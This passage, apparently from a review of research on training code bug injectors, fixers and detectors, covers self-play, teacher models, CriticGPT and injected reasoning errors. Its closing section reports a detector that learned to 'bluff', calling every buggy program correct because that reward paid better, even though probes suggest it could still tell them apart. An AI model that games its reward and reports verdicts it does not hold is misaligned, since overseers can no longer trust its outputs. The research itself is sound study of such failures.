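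The choice of reference bugs also affects which bugs the fixer repairs well. When the reference bugs came only from the two sources that involve people, the fixer repaired 67.5% of the bugs that people had inserted but only about 11% of the unedited model errors. Anyone training a detector for a particular model's code should therefore collect some of that model's errors first. A small number may be enough, since Choi and colleagues saw an improvement with just 50 reference bugs.

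### Most bugs gave no signal

A valid and realistic bug can still be useless for training. Many reinforcement-learning methods, including the one that Choi and colleagues use, compare several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its influence on training depends on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If one of four attempts succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail, or all four succeed, every $A_i$ is 0 and the fixer learns nothing from the comparison.

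A fixer's attempts at the same bug often all fail or all succeed. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 groups of four repair attempts, where each group had a different injected bug or random seed. Every attempt failed in 47 groups and succeeded in 3, and only 13 groups had both successes and failures. Those 13 useful groups came from just a few of the original tasks, so the fixer was learning from less variety than one would expect from the number of bugs.

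More attempts per bug would help somewhat. If the fixer has a 5% chance of repairing a bug on each attempt, four attempts give a mixed result 19% of the time and eight attempts 34% of the time. But eight attempts take twice as much compute, and many of the bugs will still produce no mixed result.

#### Adding a teacher

Liang and colleagues instead bring in a second model, the teacher, which attempts the same repairs and doesn't change during training. Of the 47 bugs that the fixer never repaired, the teacher repaired 17 at least once and 9 at least twice. Training then has three steps:

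1. If the fixer fails every attempt at a bug and the teacher succeeds in at least half of its own, the fixer trains on the teacher's successful repairs.
2. The updated fixer tries the bugs again. It then does reinforcement learning on those with mixed results, provided that the teacher's solve rate is higher.
3. The injector gets a reward for each bug that was useful in either of the first two steps, and a penalty for badly broken submissions.

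In an early trial, the fixer had never repaired any of five bugs. After it trained on the teacher's repairs, it fixed three of them on some attempts but not on others.

The final fixer solved 31.7% of SWE-bench Pro, up from 27.7% before training. A version of Wei and colleagues' self-play with the same base model reached 29.1%, and 29.9% when it also had repairs from the teacher. Standard deviations across repeated evaluations are between 1.1 and 1.4 points, so the 1.8-point lead over the version with teacher repairs is modest. There was also very little training; one round used 36 recorded actions as demonstrations and nine groups of attempts with mixed results.

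The teacher doesn't have to be better than the fixer overall. One that solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained fixer still helped, because it repaired some bugs that the fixer could not. The strongest teacher that Liang and colleagues tried, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, helped slightly less than a weaker one.

Rewarding the injector for usefulness made its bugs easier to fix. The share that the fixer repaired in all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, and the share that the teacher repaired this consistently rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. These percentages match 2 and 9 of 23 bugs before training and 6 and 15 of 25 after it, so the samples were probably small. The change makes sense if most bugs were too hard to begin with, in which case a reward that only favoured harder bugs would have made the problem worse.

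### From harder repairs to better detection

A difficulty reward can make training more efficient by steering the injector away from bugs that its opponent always or never handles. It can't make the bugs realistic, because neither the tests nor the solve rate shows which mistakes people or models tend to make. A line that makes the merge function return an empty list when given exactly 17 intervals causes a test failure, but hardly anyone would write it by accident. To learn which faults are likely, an injector needs examples of real errors from its training data, the project's history or a set of reference bugs.

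How hard a bug is also depends on whether the opponent has to fix it or detect it. A fixer given a failing test with touching intervals will probably repair the boundary bug at once, but a detector without that test might easily miss it. A deleted module, by contrast, is obvious but takes a lot of work to repair. An injector trained against a fixer may therefore learn to avoid some of the bugs a detector most needs to train on.

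BugLab trains its injector against a detector, which is the right opponent for training detectors, but it has no tests. The other three systems use tests but train against fixers. A system that combined tests with a detector would reward the injector when a test fails on the altered program and the detector still judges it correct. Requiring a failed test would exclude harmless edits, which BugLab could not do. The detector would also need to train on many correct programs and be penalized for false alarms, since otherwise it could defeat the injector by flagging every program.

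Even then, the injector could exploit gaps in the specification. If a test requires touching intervals to merge but the task doesn't mention them, the injector could keep earning rewards for the version with `<`, however much the detector improved. A pipeline would have to check that the specification rules out the faulty behaviour before counting a missed bug as the detector's mistake.

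## Do detectors trained on injected bugs find real errors?

Most of the training results so far measure repair, including the small gains Sonwane and colleagues got from accidental bugs. Repair starts with code known to contain a bug, whereas a detector has to determine whether there is one.

In *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, Richter and Wehrheim (2022) tested one model on 2,028 real bugs from Python packages, each of which a developer had fixed by changing a single token. When told which token was wrong, the model chose the right replacement for 73.5% of the bugs. When it had to find the bug first, it located and repaired only 39.0%. It also reported bugs in 29.5% of functions that were probably correct.

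### Why most warnings are false when bugs are rare

Suppose a detector catches 80% of buggy programs and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct ones. Its precision is the share of its warnings that are right. If $\pi$ is the share of programs that have a bug, $R$ the share of those that the detector catches and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

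Here is what happens when this detector checks 10,000 programs.

| Buggy programs | Bugs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 4 | about 1,000 | 0.4% |

The first row is the usual test set, half correct and half buggy. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) cites an estimate that real projects have about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones, which is close to the last row. For half of the warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.8% when one program in 100 is buggy, and 0.04% at the rate in the last row.

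How rare bugs are depends on where the detector is used. If the same detector checks a model's first drafts, and one in five is wrong, its precision is 67%. The precision for any mix of buggy and correct programs can be calculated from $R$, measured on a set of bugs, and $F$, measured on a set of correct programs. This works only if the test bugs resemble the ones that occur in actual use, and injected bugs may not.

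### Learning the marks of injection

The edit that injects a bug can leave marks unrelated to the fault. An injector might write `merged[-1][1]=end` in a file where every other equals sign has spaces around it. It might remove the only call to an imported function but leave the import. Or it might change `<=` to `<` below a comment saying that touching intervals should merge. A programmer who made this mistake by misunderstanding the task would probably have repeated the misunderstanding in the comment.

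A detector can learn to recognize the marks left by editing instead of the bug itself. It will then do well on held-out injected bugs, which have the same marks, but badly on real ones. Training on each buggy version together with its original prevents some shortcuts, since both come from the same project and do the same job. But only the buggy version has been edited, so the detector can still use the marks to tell them apart.

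A matched control is a third version, in which the same injector makes a similar edit that does no harm.

| Version | Condition in the merge function | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `start <= merged[-1][1]` | correct |
| Harmless edit | `not start > merged[-1][1]` | correct |
| Bug | `start < merged[-1][1]` | buggy |

Suppose a detector flags 80% of the bugs, 10% of the originals and 60% of the harmless edits. It is right 85% of the time on an equal mix of bugs and originals, but only 60% of the time on an equal mix of bugs and harmless edits, so most of its apparent skill comes from noticing edits. If it flagged only 12% of the harmless edits, signs of editing would have little effect on its output.

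The control works only if the harmless edits are as large and as unusual as the bugs and appear in the same kinds of places. Someone also has to check that the edits are harmless, and passing a few tests isn't enough to show that. The same edits can serve as correct examples in training. Allamanis and colleagues similarly added harmless rewrites to BugLab's training, which slightly improved its results on real bugs.

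### Single-token bugs, injected and real

A study by He and colleagues compared how well a detector finds injected and real bugs. They trained CuBERT, a language model with 340 million parameters pretrained on Python code, to find places where a function uses the wrong variable. The training set had one random injected bug for each correct function. The detector was close to perfect on a balanced test set with the same kind of bugs. They then replaced the injected test bugs with 336 real ones from the history of open-source projects. Precision fell by 7% and recall, the share of bugs caught, by 56%. When they added the tens of thousands of other functions from the same projects, precision dropped to 3%.

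Recall fell because the real bugs were different from the injected ones, and most of the precision was lost because real bugs were rare. To try to fix both problems, He and colleagues added a second phase of training, in which the detector saw 626 real bugs among about 119,000 functions without a known bug. The table shows how several versions of the detector did on the 336 test bugs and 61,539 other functions. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

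| Training | Real bugs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs, balanced | 119 | about 3,350 | 3.4% |
| Real bugs at their natural rate | 0 | 0 | none |
| Both sets mixed together | 81 | about 1,350 | 5.7% |
| Injected and balanced, then injected but rare | 21 | 38 | 35.6% |
| Injected and balanced, then real and rare | 46 | 25 | 64.8% |

The fourth row separates the two causes. Making injected bugs rare in the second phase removed nearly all the false alarms, but the detector also missed most of the bugs it had caught before. With real bugs in that phase instead, it caught twice as many and raised fewer false alarms. It still needed the injected bugs first, because the 626 real examples were too few for it to learn anything useful from them alone.

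The final detector still missed 86% of the real bugs. The trade-off was much better for wrong operators, where the second phase cut false alarms from about 2,250 to 197 and the number of bugs caught fell only from 241 to 216 out of 491. For swapped arguments, the second phase raised precision from 1.3% to 74%, but the detector caught only 14 of 246 bugs. Measured across all confidence thresholds, this detector was not clearly better than before, so much of the gain in precision came from raising fewer warnings.

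He and colleagues also ran the detectors on 1,118 other projects and inspected 100 random warnings of each type. For misused variables, 50 warnings pointed to bugs, 10 pointed to poor style and 40 were false alarms. For wrong operators, only 6 pointed to bugs and 80 to poor style, such as writing `== None` where Python programmers prefer `is None`. The detector had learned to flag poor style from the real fixes in its training data, some of which were labeled as bug fixes but only changed style.

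Training the injector against a detector didn't close the gap either. When BugLab's selector chose the injected bugs and training included no real ones, precision was 1.2% for misused variables and 3.1% for wrong operators. For wrong operators, though, these bugs worked better than random ones as training before the second phase. A graph network trained first on the selector's bugs caught 32% of the real bugs after the second phase, with a precision of 52%. When it was trained first on random bugs, it caught 12%, with a precision of 45%.

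#### The place or the bug?

Injected bugs may differ from real ones because they appear in the wrong places. Richter and Wehrheim's experiment helps to test this. They trained a detector on mutants made by randomly replacing variables, operators, constants and negations, then trained it further on about 33,000 real bug fixes. For comparison, they replaced the real bugs in the functions from those fixes with random mutations.

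| Training | Real bugs located | Mutants located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants only | 30.9% | 84.5% | 33.4% |
| Mutants, then mutants in functions that had real bugs | 32.6% | 85.1% | 27.7% |
| Real fixes only | 16.1% | 8.6% | 19.3% |
| Mutants, then real fixes | 44.2% | 76.0% | 29.5% |

Putting mutants into functions where programmers had made mistakes helped very little, and Richter and Wehrheim think even that small gain came from having more mutants. So the choice of function wasn't the main problem. The mutants could still have been on the wrong lines or made the wrong changes.

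Training on real fixes also made the detector worse at finding mutants. Richter and Wehrheim suggest that it forgot patterns that help only with mutants, as one would expect if it had been relying on traces left by injection. It may also have become less sensitive to kinds of bugs that are rare in practice. Only testing it on harmless edits of the same form as the mutants could distinguish these explanations.

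Results on real bugs improved as the limit on mutants per function rose to 100, then got worse as functions that allow many mutants began to dominate the data. Adding real fixes improved the results at every limit. But the false-alarm rate stayed far too high for practical use. If one function in 100 had a bug, only about 1.5% of the best detector's warnings would point to the right place.

These detectors are small and old, and they handle only bugs fixable by changing a token or swapping two arguments. Today's language models are trained on far more real code, so the gap between their performance on injected and real bugs may well be smaller, but the verifier in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* still had one.

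### CriticGPT and bugs inserted by people

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic that helps people check code written by ChatGPT. Human contractors, rather than a model, added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers to real programming requests, then explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

The contractors were also supposed to run an earlier critic three times on each bug and keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. Nobody enforced this strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find. This is a version of the difficulty reward from the previous section, except that a person inserts the bugs instead of a model.

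Next, the contractor rated four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own explanations. A reward model learned to predict these ratings. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Inserting a bug helped mainly by making critiques easier to judge, because the rater already knew one thing a good critique should mention. Raters agreed more often when they had a known bug to look for. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered answers, they did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. This comparison used GPT-4 in place of human raters, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result is good evidence that injection helped.

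#### From inserted bugs to natural ones

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors working without help, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

To test CriticGPT on natural errors, McAleese and colleagues used ChatGPT answers in which a contractor had already found a clear problem. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of these comparisons. The smaller lead could mean that CriticGPT was worse at natural errors, but people also did better on them, which would shrink the lead even if CriticGPT's performance hadn't changed. Somebody had already noticed every bug in this set, so the test provides little evidence about errors that people miss.

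Comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT gives clearer evidence of distribution shift. The version of CriticGPT that wrote critiques without search did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors seldom inserted. Its training still partly carried over to natural bugs, where it missed less and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

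McAleese and colleagues separately tested the critic on errors that people had overlooked. They ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that had been rated flawless. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only the answers it had flagged, and reading a critique can also lead someone to treat a minor point as serious.

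On hard competition problems, giving contractors a critique of each solution made no significant difference to their accuracy. They saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The failing solutions contained natural errors from a model that had needed many attempts to solve the problem, and the critics couldn't identify those errors.

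#### False alarms and marks of editing

CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than ChatGPT but more than people did. In one published example, it flagged a function for opening a file only for reading, although the task required nothing else. Critics that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones, partly because a longer list is more likely to include any given problem.

To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

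$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" does not determine which value would be best for training ChatGPT. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

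McAleese and colleagues also checked for marks of editing by training classifiers to tell altered answers from unaltered ones. Small classifiers did poorly, which rules out the most obvious marks. Larger ones did better, but they may have detected either the bugs or the editing. Distinguishing the two would require harmless edits by the same contractors. The critics seem not to have relied on the same cues as the classifiers, because they still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

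### Injected errors in chains of reasoning

One solution might be to inject errors that match the ones a model makes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on written reasoning, where injected errors can be compared exactly with the model's own.

The experiments used three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model trained only on correct solutions, written out step by step. In the second version's training data, a fifth of the solutions contained one to four injected errors. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The model was trained to produce these words and the correction but not the error, so it learned to notice errors without learning to make them.

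The researchers studied the mistakes that models made in multiplication, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and designed the injector to imitate them. To test the imitation, they took 100 incorrect model solutions and drew 10,000 injected errors for the step where each solution went wrong. The model's exact error appeared at least once in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

In the main test, the second version continued a solution that was cut off right after an error. The error came either from the injector or from the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the second version announced a mistake.

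| Model and task | Injected errors | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Coverage of the model's errors wasn't enough for Gemma. The most striking fall, from 94% to 8%, was on Sudoku, but the coverage figures are only for multiplication. Some of that fall could be because the injected Sudoku errors didn't match the real ones.

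How often the injector produces a particular error may matter more than whether it ever does. In multiplication, the injector assigned a probability above 15% to the model's exact error in about 70% of cases for Qwen and 30% for Gemma, and Qwen recognised far more of its own errors than Gemma did. This compares only two models, which also differ in other ways, but it suggests that an injector should match the frequencies of real errors as well as their types.

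Where an error occurs probably matters too. The injector put errors at random steps, but a model's own errors occur where it judges a wrong step to be correct, so it is likely to accept that step again when asked to check it. Consistent with this, after Qwen announced a mistake in its multiplication, it corrected only 40% of its own errors, compared with 99% of the injected ones, and it often repeated the same wrong step. Sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 made little difference.

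For code, this is only a warning, because the models were tiny, the tasks were toy problems, and each model checked errors from a close copy of itself. A separate detector might not miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code, although Gu and colleagues found that models were no worse at judging their own wrong programs than those of other models. Wu, Kapur and colleagues also didn't penalise a model for announcing a mistake after a correct step, so these figures come without a false-alarm rate.

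They briefly tried asking language models to inject the errors instead. The models often made implausible errors or revealed the error by mentioning it, much like the injectors that add telltale comments to their bugs.

#### Making the rest of the chain fit

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) got better results by injecting errors into logical arguments. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the whole answer. To train one, the researchers built a correct argument in formal logic and had a prover check every step. They then replaced one step with an error, such as using a rule backwards. For most types of error, the prover also had to confirm that the new conclusion didn't follow from the steps before it.

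The program then recomputed the remaining steps as if the wrong conclusion were true. Otherwise, later steps would contradict the error, and a detector could find it by looking for the contradiction. In code, an undefined name reveals a half-finished renaming in the same way. Finally, a translation into ordinary language used the same people, objects and wording for both versions, so that differences in style would not reveal which one had the error.

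Chi and Wang tested their process reward model by having it choose among eight answers that a language model wrote to each question. Averaged over seven sets of logic and language problems, training on the injected errors raised the score from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen-2.5-7B. The best reward models trained on other step-by-step data scored 57.5% and 61.0%, only 1.6 and 0.5 points lower.

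The wrong answers in this test were ordinary model errors, so training on injected errors helped with natural ones. But choosing among eight answers is easier than judging one. A selector that scores every answer too low can still rank them correctly, whereas a detector with the same fault would flag everything.

The ability to locate an error carried over less well. ProcessBench contains written solutions to mathematics problems quite unlike the training data, and the model has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The score combines success at both on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama's average rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 injected examples and 19.2 with 20,000. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may miss many of the errors that models make in freer reasoning.

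### Paying a detector to name a failing input

A detector that only has to label a program buggy can be right by recognizing traces of the injection rather than the error itself. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov's detector must also give an input on which the program fails. Traces of the injection may still help it locate the bug, but to find a failing input it has to work out what the code does.

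Fixed rules, such as swapping a comparison, shifting a number by one or dropping a condition, produced 7,358 usable mutants. Before training, the detector, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, classified 62% of mutants as buggy and 71% of correct programs as correct. After training on 1,059 examples, these rates rose to 66% and 80%, and 73.5% of the failing inputs it generated were valid.

Reinforcement learning came next, and its results depended on the rewards. The detector earned $r$ for a valid failing input and nothing for an invalid one. Since no test can prove a program correct, the answer "correct" earned a fixed amount $b$ even when the program was a mutant. Bottman and Oblomkov call this answer a bluff when the program has a bug. If a share $p$ of the proposed inputs is valid, then looking for one in a buggy program pays better than bluffing when

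$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

In one run, $b$ was 0.3 and $r$ was 0.388, so trying to find a failing input earned $0.735 \times 0.388 \approx 0.285$ on average, slightly less than the 0.3 for a bluff. Within 20 steps of training, the detector labeled every mutant as correct. The table shows the final results of this run and three others on 337 mutants and 337 correct programs. The last column shows results for the case where one program in 100 has a bug.

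| Value of $pr/b$ | Mutants called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Precision if bugs are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | none |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | about 12% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 1.7% |

With a ratio of 2, the detector caught eight percentage points more mutants and raised about as many false alarms as before. With a ratio of 3, it caught nearly all the mutants but flagged more than half of the correct programs as buggy. The more conservative detector, trained with a ratio of 1.25, would have the best precision when bugs are rare, though its results were still changing when training ended. Each row is a single run, so small differences between rows mean little. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, showed a similar pattern.

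A ratio just above 1 is not enough for a smooth start, because the detector also trains on correct programs. Each reward for calling a correct program correct also makes it more likely to call mutants correct. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of mutants it called buggy fell to zero before recovering. Conversely, large rewards for finding bugs made the detector more likely to call correct code buggy. When Bottman and Oblomkov left correct programs out of training, it soon called everything buggy.

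A detector that bluffs may still be able to recognise the bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a simpler task, deciding whether a statement followed from a set of rules. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. After the model had started bluffing, the same classifier could still distinguish well between statements that followed from the rules and those that didn't. They didn't run this test on code.

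All the test bugs were mutants made by the same rules as the training bugs, so these results don't measure how well the detector finds natural errors. The experiment would be easy to extend to the wrong programs that language models write for MBPP tasks, because those also have a reference solution to compare against. The same checker could confirm whether the detector's inputs expose real mistakes, and running the detector on the same models' correct programs would measure its false-alarm rate.
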